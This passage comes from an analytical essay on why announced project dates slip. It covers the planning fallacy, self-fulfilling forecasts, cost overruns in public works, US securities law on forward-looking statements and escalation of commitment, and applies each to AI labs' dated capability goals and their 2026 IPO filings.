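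Another of Byram's experiments fits the 2016 model less well. The model implies that people become less optimistic as a task approaches, unless they have set themselves a deadline. In the experiment, people estimated how long they would need to assemble a computer stand. Six months ahead, when they did not know whether they would have to do it, they estimated 66 minutes on average. Just before starting, they estimated 48, and they ended up taking 76. Defenders of the model could reply that people had more dread to relieve once they knew they had to build the stand, but they still became more optimistic when the model implies they should have become less so.

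The theory has also changed to fit an awkward result. The 2008 version implied that paying people for accuracy should make them finish sooner, because realistic workers do more at the start. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledged that the anagram experiment did not show this. In the 2016 version, beliefs affect only how people divide the work between periods, not the total amount, so Brunnermeier and colleagues counted the same result as consistent with the theory. They also recognised that the existing experiments on pay could not test whether beliefs change behaviour, and proposed one that could.

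In the model, an intermediate deadline is a remedy for late rushes. A worker who foresees that she will slack in the first week may agree in advance to complete a minimum amount by the end of that week. But she will set a looser deadline than a realistic outsider would, because she underestimates the total amount of work.

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) had found much the same pattern in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, which Brunnermeier and colleagues review. In one study, 60 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proofread three texts over three weeks, with penalties for lateness. Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, those who chose their own deadlines found fewer, and those with only a final deadline found the fewest. Students who spaced their own deadlines evenly did about as well as those assigned weekly ones.

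In these experiments, deadlines improved the work more clearly than optimistic predictions did. Students in the planning-fallacy research likewise finished shortly before their external deadlines but well after the dates they had predicted. A published date resembles a deadline if missing it has consequences for the company, but it is only a prediction if the company can postpone it without consequences. Intermediate dates also do more than the final one to spread the work out, so OpenAI's September 2026 goal of a research intern probably did more to organise the work in its first year than the March 2028 goal did.

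### Dates that change their own outcome

A simple example shows what an organisation would gain from an early date if the date did speed up the work. Suppose that a company announces that a project will take p months, and that the actual time in months is

T = 10 + 0.5p

Each month that the company takes off its announcement brings completion forward by half a month.

| Announced time | Actual time | Slip |
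|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 14 months | 6 months late |
| 12 months | 16 months | 4 months late |
| 16 months | 18 months | 2 months late |
| 20 months | 20 months | on time |
| 24 months | 22 months | 2 months early |

Only an announcement of 20 months matches the actual finish. If the company announces 12 months, it finishes in 16, which is 4 months late but 4 months sooner than if it had announced 20. If it adds a margin and announces 24, it beats that date but takes longer than it needed to. A record of meeting every date therefore does not prove good management.

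The best date depends on how much the company minds being wrong. Suppose it minimises

T + c(T − p)²

where c is the weight it gives to accuracy. Writing s for the slip, T − p, the equation for T gives T = 20 − s. The company is then minimising 20 − s + cs², which is lowest when s = 0.5/c. If c is 0.125, the company announces 12 months and expects to take 16. If it cares four times as much about accuracy, it announces 18 and expects to take 19. However large c is, as long as it is finite, the company chooses a date that it expects to miss.

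When the penalty depends on the square of the slip, a very small slip brings almost no penalty, while the time saved is proportional to the slip. Critics who forgive small delays and punish large ones therefore give companies a reason to be slightly late every time. If instead each month of slip hurts the company more than a month of delay does, with no discount for small slips, its best choice is 20 months with no slip.

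Young (2024), in *Expectations or rational expectations*, reaches a related conclusion with a different model. A planner sets a goal for a doer, who dislikes falling short but wants to work less than the planner would like. The planner's best goal is one the doer achieves if they disagree slightly about effort, but one the doer misses if they disagree a lot. The planner and the doer can be the same person at different times, such as an athlete who sets a goal in the evening and has to train in the morning. Young cites a survey in which only 25% of marathon runners achieved the finishing time they set themselves.

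The example depends on the 0.5, which is how much the actual time responds to the announced time. If the announcement has no effect, T is 20 months whatever the company says, so announcing 12 months makes the project 8 months late without speeding it up.

The experiments give a rough estimate of individuals' response. The anagram solvers who expected to take 1.7 minutes less finished about 0.1 minutes sooner, a response of about 0.06. In the computer tutorial experiment, Brunnermeier and colleagues note that students who tied their prediction to their record both predicted and took 7.0 days. Compared with students who had no reminder, they predicted 1.5 days more and took 0.2 days more, a response of about 0.13. Neither experiment was designed to measure this, and the differences in finishing times are small enough to be due to chance. But if the response were 0.1, so that T = 18 + 0.1p,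 announcing 12 months would make the project finish less than a month sooner and more than 7 months after the announced date.

Organisations could respond to early dates more strongly than individuals do, because managers can move people and equipment to meet them. Pachocki described OpenAI's research dates as the way the company plans and organises, and a plan can redirect thousands of processors whether or not it inspires anyone. The whole company benefits less than the favoured project, though, because the people and processors come from other work. If a lab takes them from safety work to meet a capability date, it delays the safety work.

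Publishing a prediction can affect whether it comes true. Simon (1954), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, considered a pollster whose published forecast sways some voters towards the leading or trailing candidate. He showed that the pollster can still publish a correct forecast, provided that the voters' reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) made a similar argument about economic forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

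The company's dates illustrate the proof. Announcing zero months is too early because the project would take 10, and announcing 40 months is too late because the project would take 30. If the actual time changes without jumps as the announced time increases, some announcement between 0 and 40 months must equal the time the project actually takes.

If completion time jumps at some announced date, there may be no accurate date to announce. Suppose that staff give up on any date less than 18 months away and take 20 months, but take a later date seriously and finish in 16. If the company announces 16 months, the work takes 20, and if it announces 20, the work takes 16. A jump can also make more than one date accurate. If staff finish in 16 months whenever the date is less than 18 months away, and otherwise relax and take 20, both 16 and 20 come true when announced. By announcing 16, the company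 finishes four months sooner than if it had announced 20, and is still on time. The earlier date is then both motivating and accurate, which may explain how companies met some dates that outsiders thought impossible.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such forecasts in *Performative Prediction*, which concerns machine-learning systems whose predictions affect what they predict. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction is performatively stable if it is still the best one given the outcomes it causes. In the company's case, the stable prediction is 20 months.

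A forecaster can sometimes reach a stable prediction by repeatedly updating it to match the latest outcome. If a company announces 12 months, takes 16, announces 16 for its next similar project and takes 18, its later announcements will be 18, 19 and 19.5, approaching 20. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of updating works when outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. But their proof concerns forecasters who want to reduce their error. A company that also wants to finish quickly will keep announcing 12, and its delays will continue even though it has learned everything it can from them.

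Staff will also learn from the delays. After several projects that were announced for 12 months and took 16, they are likely to expect 16 when told 12, and the announced date will hurry them less. A manager who then announces 10 months to restore the effect will miss the date by more and probably gain little speed. Early dates should therefore work best for organisations that seldom use them or have usually met them.

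## Dates announced to win credibility

Employees can learn to discount their company's dates, but investors, recruits and officials have usually seen fewer of them pass. A company can also gain from impressing these outsiders, and an estimate can change just because someone is listening. *The social implications of planning* (Pezzo et al., 2006) tested this effect in an experiment with 85 people. Participants finished one task and then predicted how long a second would take. Some gave their predictions aloud to an experimenter they already knew, while the others predicted anonymously. The spoken predictions were too short, as in most research on the planning fallacy, but the anonymous ones showed no such bias.

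The spoken predictions also correlated less strongly with the actual times, which suggests that people shortened their estimates by different amounts. If so, a listener can't correct for the bias by adding back a fixed amount, and will be worse at telling who will finish first.

Pezzo and colleagues expected a recent failure to increase the bias, since people who have just looked slow might want to repair that impression. They made half the participants believe they had failed to finish the first task on time, but this had no significant effect on either kind of prediction. Each of the four groups had only about 21 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a company will overpromise because it missed its last date.

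Buehler and colleagues asked their thesis students for predictions by telephone, so the students may have been optimistic partly to impress the caller. An executive announcing a date on a livestream has a much larger audience to impress and has had more time to consider what that audience wants to hear.

### Error or deception in public works

Researchers have argued for decades about whether people who want a project approved give low estimates by mistake or on purpose. Most of the evidence is about the cost of roads and railways, but the same question applies to dates. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport schemes. In *When Planners Lie with Numbers* (1989) and later work, he described forecasters who revised their figures until their superiors were satisfied, whether or not they could justify the result.

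Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in total, with the estimates made when the decision to build was taken, adjusting for inflation. Costs overran in almost nine projects out of ten. The average overrun was 28% overall, and about 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

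"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters gained experience. The forecasts it examined were mostly too low, and the gap had not shrunk in 70 years. It concluded that error could not explain the pattern, which was best explained by "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying".

That conclusion is stronger than the figures justify. The planning fallacy also produces errors in one direction, and it persists even in people who have missed their own schedules for years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought it unlikely that a whole profession would fail to learn for so long, but forecasters learn little if they change jobs before the railway opens. Flyvbjerg later treated delusion and deception as explanations that can both apply.

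Eliasson and Fosgerau argued in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) that honest estimates can also look dishonest because of how officials choose projects. Suppose three railways will each cost $100 million, and unbiased forecasters estimate $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. If the government builds only the railway that looks cheapest, it pays 25% more than the estimate, although nobody lied and the three estimates were right on average. Reporters may select AI dates in a similar way. If ten researchers at a lab give honest but different dates, reporters are likely to repeat the earliest.

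In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked how cost overruns are measured. They argued that the estimate available when a government decides to build often comes before the detailed design, and that the project may then change. If a city adds two stations to a railway line, the extra cost is not an error in the original estimate. Overruns are much smaller when researchers measure them from the signing of the construction contract. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018) that the early estimate is the right baseline because the government based its decision on it.

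Both baselines are legitimate. The early estimate shows whether the people who approved the project had good information, and the contract price shows how well the builders managed the work. Choosing a baseline is also a problem for a lab's dates, since a lab may revise a date several times and may also change what it means by an "AI researcher". In both cases, the size of the overrun does not reveal what the forecaster believed, so Wachs's interviews are better evidence of deception than the 258 projects, even though the interviews cover fewer cases and depend on people's own accounts.

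### What a lab can gain or lose

An early date can be worth a lot to a company that is raising money. Suppose investors discount future income by 20% a year, and a new capability will be worth $100 billion when it arrives. It is worth about $48 billion today if they expect it in four years and $69 billion if they expect it in two. Bringing the date forward by two years raises its present value by 44%, without any change to the technology.

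Investors in AI companies are paying largely for future growth. SpaceX, which owns the frontier lab xAI, sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion when it went public in 2026, or about 94 times its 2025 revenue. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the offering depended more on expected growth than on the existing business. SpaceX raised a record $75 billion in June. Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks also used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total at closing to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

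A date can also influence people other than investors. A researcher with several job offers may prefer the lab that expects to reach a milestone first, and officials may approve a power station sooner if they think a data centre will need it next year. A customer who believes a better product is six months away may put off signing a long contract with a competitor.

Software companies have long announced products well before they existed. Microsoft announced Windows in November 1983 and released it two years later. Critics call such products vaporware and disagree about whether the delays are accidental. In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) modelled a company that announces an unrealistically early date to discourage a rival from entering its market. The bluff can work only if some early dates are genuine, since otherwise the rival would ignore them all. Their data on software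 products were consistent with some companies deliberately announcing unrealistic dates for this purpose.

Frontier labs probably can't deter one another by announcing early dates. Their rivals already have the staff and computing power, so they are more likely to respond by speeding up.

*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) found that companies lost about 5% of their market value on average when they announced that a product would be late. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when they made most of their predictions, so they didn't face this penalty. People can also disagree about whether a given system counts as an AI researcher, so a missed date is harder to establish than it is for a car. A lab that misses a date may lose some credibility with people who follow it closely, but that loss is small compared with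 the money it can raise.

### Warnings and sales pitches

The benefits described so far come from promising something good, but a lab can also announce that something dangerous is close, perhaps because it wants governments to act. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a blog post in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that the company's AI might soon be able to improve itself without much human involvement. Part of their evidence was that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development while preparing to sell shares to the public.

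Less than five months later, Anthropic presented the same process to investors as one of its biggest structural advantages, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public, and it could be the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Claude was running experiments, generating training data and writing code for its successors, which Anthropic called "closing the loop". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this the core business plan and noted Anthropic's claim that the company would lose to its rivals without it.

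The expectation that AI will soon build better AI can therefore support arguments for both regulation and buying shares. A cynic might call the June warning marketing, since a dangerous product sounds powerful, while a sympathetic reader might call it advocacy. Favaro and Clark may also simply have written what they believed. The blog post would read much the same in all three cases, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

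Other audiences give labs reasons to name later dates. A lab that wants to avoid regulation, or that has promised expensive safeguards for when dangerous capabilities arrive, will prefer to say that those capabilities are far off. Businesses that build on a lab's models want release dates they can plan around, which gives the lab a reason to add extra time to its estimates.

Labs have motives to name both early and late dates, so a critic can find a motive to explain almost any date a lab gives. A motive is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Comparing what the same person told different audiences at about the same time would give better evidence, as in the experiment with spoken and anonymous predictions. A lab's private messages and spending would also help, because a company that expects a breakthrough next year should be buying different things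 from one that expects it in ten years.

Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) compares chief executive Elon Musk's promotion of AI data centres in orbit with the company's far more cautious filing for investors. In the filing, SpaceX warned that these plans relied on unproven technologies and might never become commercially viable.

This shows that the audience affected what the company said, but it doesn't show what Musk believed. The filing also has an audience, so it isn't equivalent to an anonymous prediction. As Reuters pointed out, US law requires companies to describe their risks, and doing so helps protect them from lawsuits. Musk's real estimate could be anywhere between the two versions.

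### How US law treats a dated claim

Shareholders in the United States can sue a company that misled them, and by the early 1990s executives were complaining that they risked a lawsuit whenever a projection failed. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a legal protection, called a safe harbour, for forward-looking statements. These include a company's plans and objectives for its future products.

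A company can protect a forward-looking statement by identifying it as such and adding meaningful warnings about the specific factors that could make the result different. Even without those warnings, shareholders lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Several appeals courts treat these as separate defences, so in those courts good enough warnings can protect a date that the executive privately didn't believe.

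Judges also dismiss legal claims based on vague optimism, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. OpenAI's statement that it was "making strong progress toward" an automated researcher might well count as puffery, but "by March 2028" is too specific to qualify.

Tesla's shareholders sued the company over a dated production goal in *Wochos v. Tesla*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2021. In May 2017, Tesla had said that its preparations were on track to support production of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week at some point that year. It first reached that rate at the end of June 2018, about six months late. The shareholders alleged that employees had told Musk, who also runs Tesla, that the goal was impossible.

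The court upheld the dismissal. It reasoned that a company announcing a goal implies that it can reach the goal from its current position, and that if shareholders could treat this implication as a separate claim about the present, the safe harbour would protect almost nothing. The court therefore treated "on track" as part of the goal, even though the phrase describes the present in ordinary speech. A specific false statement about the present, such as an invented number of cars already built, would not have had the same protection. The judges did not need to decide whether the 2017 date had ever been realistic, so Tesla's victory is not evidence that it was.

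Congress limited the safe harbour to companies that already file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The safe harbour therefore didn't cover OpenAI's 2025 livestream, although the general law against securities fraud applies to private companies too. Congress also excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

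A company can still give a date in that document. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A lab that gave a year for building an AI researcher might therefore have to explain how it arrived at the year and mention any internal evidence against it, so leaving the year out is safer.

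### Dates in the labs' 2026 filings

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives no calendar date on its cover even for the sale of the shares, which was to begin "as soon as practicable" after the registration took effect. This standard legal wording ties the timing to an event that has to happen first, much as an if-then commitment does.

Mowshowitz read the filing closely and listed ten main points, none of which is a date for a new capability. This is only indirect evidence about a document of more than 300 pages, but Mowshowitz writes about AI timelines and would probably have listed such a date if the filing had contained one. The passages that other readers quoted are about uncertainty. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quoted a warning that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after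 it has occurred". It would be awkward for a company that gives this warning to also predict when the acceleration will happen.

Anthropic was more definite about spending. TechSpot reported that the company had committed at least $114.5 billion to Google and planned to buy up to $150 billion more of Google's AI chips between 2028 and 2031. Contracts like these are a better guide to a company's expectations than a speech, because the company loses money if it is wrong. They show that Anthropic expects to need enormous computing power in those years, but not what it expects its models to be capable of.

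Readers disagreed about how frank the warnings in Anthropic's S-1 were. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, thought them perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company trying to go public, and quoted one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both could be right, since Nolan compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz judged it against the danger itself.

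Anthropic's S-1 refers investors to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of dated safety goals. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, Anthropic said it would use the roadmap and its safety framework to deal with the risks of its technology.

SpaceX did put a date in its filing, but for a rocket, not an AI system. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* reported that the company expected Starship to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026. That date was only months away, and engineers can describe exactly what delivering a payload means. OpenAI's date for "a full AI researcher" was more than two years off when the company announced it, and that goal is much harder to define.

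OpenAI has not had to make the same choice in public. It submitted a draft S-1 confidentially in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By late October, Parekh (2026) was reporting in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the listing was expected in 2027. If OpenAI goes ahead, its lawyers will have to decide whether to repeat the March 2028 goal in a prospectus that the safe harbour doesn't cover.

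## Escalation of commitment after a date is announced

A company often learns that it will miss a published date long before the date arrives. When a training run disappoints or a security upgrade takes twice as long as planned, the people who announced the date have to decide whether to spend more on meeting it, change it or give it up. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already invested or said. Most of their experiments concern money, not dates, and other researchers have had trouble replicating the best-known result.

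### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and briefly justified their choice. The other half were told that a predecessor had made the choice. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept declining. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

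In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) later gave much the same problem to OpenAI's o4-mini 2,000 times. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who chose the division | How it then did | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Badly | $13.1 million | $4.7 million |
| The participant | Well | $9.2 million | $14.4 million |
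| A predecessor | Badly | $9.4 million | $5.2 million |
| A predecessor | Well | $8.4 million | $14.2 million |

Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it $3.6 million more in research money than students who had inherited one. A belief that struggling divisions need the money most doesn't explain the difference, because students in both groups could have held it.

The extra commitment may not last. In *Escalation*, Staw and Fox (1977) had participants make a series of investments while they kept getting bad news. Those responsible for the original choice invested more at first, but this difference faded in later rounds.

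Attempts to repeat the 1976 result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers failed to replicate it in *Economics and Business Review* (2021). Their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek had also found little sign of escalation in *Escalation Bias* (1993), which made seven comparisons involving advertising and product design. But *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported Staw. So did Martens and Orzen's experiment in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), in which people reacted differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they had made the original investment.

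Białek and colleagues left out the step in which students justified their first choice. This matters here because an executive who announces a date usually explains it in public and is more committed to it than someone who has only moved a slider on a screen. Even so, responsibility for a bad decision probably has a smaller and less reliable effect than Staw's figures suggest.

The model did the opposite of Staw's students and cut funding for failing divisions, cutting slightly more when it had chosen the division itself. In another test, Barkett and colleagues told it to play an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades, and it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the executive also held stock options tied to the division, so self-interest could explain the choice.

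### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that no later decision can recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked 61 students to imagine they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. The trips fell on the same weekend, and neither ticket was refundable. Thirty-three chose Michigan, although the money was gone either way.

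The researchers also sold season tickets at a university theatre, giving randomly chosen buyers $2 or $7 off the usual $15 price. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. The difference disappeared in the second half.

Another of their experiments is closer to a research programme. Students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. When the company had not started the project and an employee proposed spending $1 million on such a plane, only 10 of 60 students agreed. Raising the proposed amount to $10 million produced the same split.

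This comparison isolates the effect of past spending less well than the ski trip comparison does. Students who continued the project would get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, and neither of the other groups was offered such a low price. Some may have wanted to finish because little work remained, regardless of what the company had already spent.

Arkes and Blumer also asked other students how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Those whose company had already invested put the chance at 41% on average, compared with 34% for the rest. The researchers could not tell whether the higher estimate encouraged people to continue or helped them justify continuing. In either case, a company that spends heavily to meet an announced date may become more confident in it without any new evidence.

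People also hold on to things they have worked for. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants earn a lottery ticket by doing a task, then offered to swap it for a strictly better one. About 23% kept the ticket they had earned. The researchers attributed roughly a third of this to people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

### Why people persist

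Staw attributed escalation to self-justification, since people can avoid admitting a bad choice to themselves by acting as though it will still work out. Arkes and Blumer suggested a related motive, the wish not to seem wasteful, since stopping means admitting that the money already spent achieved nothing. People may also want to save face with others, which matters more after a public announcement than in an anonymous questionnaire.

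Another explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. It holds that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in millions. A lab that has spent $100 million on a failing project feels 10 units of pain if it stops. It could instead spend another $21 million for a 10% chance of earning back the full $121 million. Its expected pain is then

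0.9 × √121 = 9.9

so it continues. This is a poor bet, because the lab is paying $21 million for an expected return of $12.1 million. A newcomer with no losses, who feels gains on the same scale, would have a 10% chance of gaining $100 million and a 90% chance of losing $21 million. She would value the bet at 0.1 × √100 − 0.9 × √21, or about −3.1, and would refuse it.

Being close to finishing a project also encourages people to continue. This is often sensible, because only the remaining cost matters and it may be small. But someone building a plane can count the missing parts, whereas a lab trying to automate research can't know whether it is 90% of the way there.

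*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman et al., 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more when they have already spent more money and time. It noted that researchers had concentrated on projects and individual psychology and had neglected social and organisational causes, which probably matter most when a whole company has announced a date.

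### Shoreham, 1966 to 1989

The Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York State shows how such causes can build up over decades. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, a study of the plant's history, Ross and Staw (1993) expected managers to continue a project for economic reasons at first, later also to protect their reputations, and eventually because the organisation depended on it.

In 1966, the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear plant that it expected to cost about $75 million and open in 1973. Demand for electricity was growing and nuclear power looked cheap, so the plan was reasonable. The company then chose a larger reactor, and local opponents fought its application for a construction permit, which it did not receive until 1973.

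During the 1970s, costs rose, the opening date moved repeatedly, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than the company had expected. By then, managers had spent years publicly defending the plant, and cancelling it would have meant conceding to their opponents.

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, federal regulators required plans for evacuating people near reactors. Suffolk County, where the Shoreham plant stood, decided in 1983 that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in planning. The state's governor supported the county. Shoreham was nearly finished, and its owner had put so much money into it that cancelling it might have bankrupted the company.

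A new chief executive took over in 1984, cut jobs and continued the project. The company gave up only in 1989, when it agreed to hand the Shoreham plant to the state for $1 and the state agreed to let it raise electricity prices. The plant had cost about $5.5 billion, more than 70 times the original estimate, and had never operated commercially.

Self-justification can't be the whole explanation, because the new chief executive hadn't started the project and still continued it for five years. Sunk costs don't have to be the cause either, because repeated optimism about the remaining work can look like attachment to past spending. Suppose a company believes at every annual review that another $500 million will finish a plant worth $2 billion. It should continue each time, even if it ignores everything it has spent, and after ten such reviews it will have spent $5 billion.

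The agreement with the state let the company stop without going bankrupt. A frontier lab could face a similar problem if it has signed large contracts for computing power, expecting to reach a research goal on time. It might have to defend the date to keep its lenders, whatever its researchers believed.

### When persisting makes sense

Some persistence is rational even when a project will probably fail. Suppose a lab can run one more experiment for $10 million. The experiment has a 20% chance of showing that the method works, in which case the lab can spend another $20 million to get a result worth $100 million. The expected gain is 0.2 × $80 million − $10 million, or $6 million, so the lab should run the experiment and stop if the result is bad.

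Persisting can also earn trust. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, told people about a chief executive whose product was 90% complete when a competitor launched a better one. People thought the executive had more integrity if he finished the product than if he abandoned it. In a second experiment, 602 participants entrusted 60% of their money to people said to have persisted when faced with the same choice, and 47% to people said to have stopped. In a third, participants who persisted returned 35% of the money they received and those who stopped returned 31%, so the extra trust had some basis.

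In experiments from Umphres's (2020) dissertation, people rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they continued after an earlier investment, but the pattern reversed when there had been none. A leader who has already made a large public commitment may therefore gain more from continuing than a newcomer would. But that gain goes partly to the leader, while the company pays for the failing project.

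Dorison and colleagues tested whether people escalate more when others are watching, as they should if they escalate mainly to manage their reputations. Across 1,589 participants, the researchers found no difference in escalation between public and private decisions. They suggested that people may have absorbed how others would judge them and act accordingly even when alone.

A company could find out why it is persisting with a project by giving the evidence to reviewers who had no part in announcing the date. It would ask them whether they would continue if no outsider would ever learn of the decision, and whether they would continue if the decision were public. If more experiments are worth running for the information they would provide, the reviewers will recommend continuing in both cases. If reputation is the reason, they will recommend continuing only when the decision is public. If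 they would stop in both cases but the original managers want to continue, escalation is the likely explanation. The managers may know something that the evidence leaves out, so the company should also ask them to name, before the next experiment, a result that would make them stop.

### "Merely early"

People can also remain committed to a forecast without spending anything. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about world politics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how they defended the ones that failed. Some said they had been right about what would happen and wrong only about when. Experts who had predicted that Europe's monetary union would collapse, for example, could say that it still would. Others argued that the predicted event had almost happened, or that an unforeseeable shock had prevented it. Experts whose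 forecasts had failed used these defences more than those whose forecasts had come true, and often remained nearly as confident as before.

Such a defence is sometimes correct, particularly for a technology that is improving steadily. But someone who makes it should still change her forecast. In the earlier illustration, a company gave itself a 30% chance of finishing by March 2028, 50% by December 2028 and 90% by June 2031. Suppose that March 2028 passes without success and the company has learned nothing else. For any later date t, its new probability is

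(F(t) − 0.3) / 0.7

The chance of finishing by December 2028 has fallen from 50% to about 29%. If the original probability rises evenly between December 2028 and June 2031, the new median is about November 2029. Even a company whose beliefs were sound should therefore move its median forecast back by about 11 months. A company that keeps the old median and says it was merely early is ignoring the evidence of the miss.

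### What missing a deadline does to motivation

Executives may avoid admitting a missed deadline because they fear that their staff will lose heart. Wilcox, Laran and colleagues (2016) found in *How Being Busy Can Increase Motivation and Reduce Task Completion Time* that missing a deadline can reduce motivation, but mainly in people who are not busy. They asked 201 people to describe a task planned for the coming week. Some described a task they had meant to finish the week before, and others described one with no missed deadline. The researchers also varied how busy people felt by changing the answer options for a question about how busy they had been.

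Among people who felt less busy, those who had missed a deadline rated their motivation at 4.76 out of 7, compared with 5.37 for those who hadn't. Among people who felt busy, those who had missed a deadline reported higher motivation (5.49 versus 5.03), though that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers argued that busy people feel they are using their time well, so a missed deadline seems less like a failure to them.

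In a later study, Wilcox and colleagues followed 247 people who had missed a deadline of their own. Those who had been busier when they missed it were more likely to finish the task in the following week. Those who were busier during that week were less likely to finish, presumably because they had less time.

The researchers also analysed 586,808 completed tasks from a to-do list application. When users had other unfinished tasks, tasks whose deadlines never moved took 12 days on average, and tasks whose deadlines moved at least once took 26. When users had no other unfinished tasks, the averages were 19 and 38 days. These differences don't show that moving a deadline delays the work, because difficult tasks take longer and also give people more occasions to change the date.

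Frontier lab employees rarely run out of work, so these results give their managers little reason to hide a missed date. The risk of hiding one is probably greater for a small team whose only project is late.

### Five responses to a slipping date

A company that expects to miss an announced date can respond in ways that make its forecasts look more accurate than they were.

| Response | Effect on accuracy |
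|---|---|
| Add resources | Can make the date come true, but may delay other work |
| Narrow the definition | Turns a miss into an apparent success |
| Move the date | Improves the current forecast, but can hide the original error |
| Retire the goal | Removes a likely miss from the record |
| Admit the miss | Preserves the record and lets others correct later dates |

Adding resources is the only one of these responses that can make the original date accurate, but it doesn't always work. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff have to train them. Adding processors doesn't cause this delay, but a lab may take them from safety research, so outsiders should judge the lab's capability and safety dates together.

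Narrowing the definition is harder to detect, especially if the original goal was vague. Whether OpenAI met its September 2026 goal depends on what counts as a research intern. A company may have good reasons to clarify a term as it learns more. But if it does so only when the date is close, and always in ways that make success easier, its record is weak evidence of its ability to forecast.

Moving the date corrects the forecast, but the company also needs to keep the old date visible. Otherwise, it can postpone a goal five times, meet the final date and seem to have been on time.

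Leaving retired goals out of a count distorts it, even when the company had a good reason to retire them. If a company sets ten dated goals, meets four on time, finishes two late and retires four, it has met 40% of its dates. Counting only the six goals it completed raises the figure to 67%. Anthropic has both moved and retired some of its dated safety goals, so how outsiders count them affects how reliable the company appears.

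When a company admits that it missed an announced date, others can see how late it was and use that to judge its next date, though the admission doesn't help the late project. The admission is most useful if it includes the original wording of the announcement, the date when the company first expected to be late, and a new estimate. A company that waits until the deadline has passed to admit the delay may have known about it for months while customers and officials were still planning around the old date.

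## How AI labs' dates for new capabilities have held up

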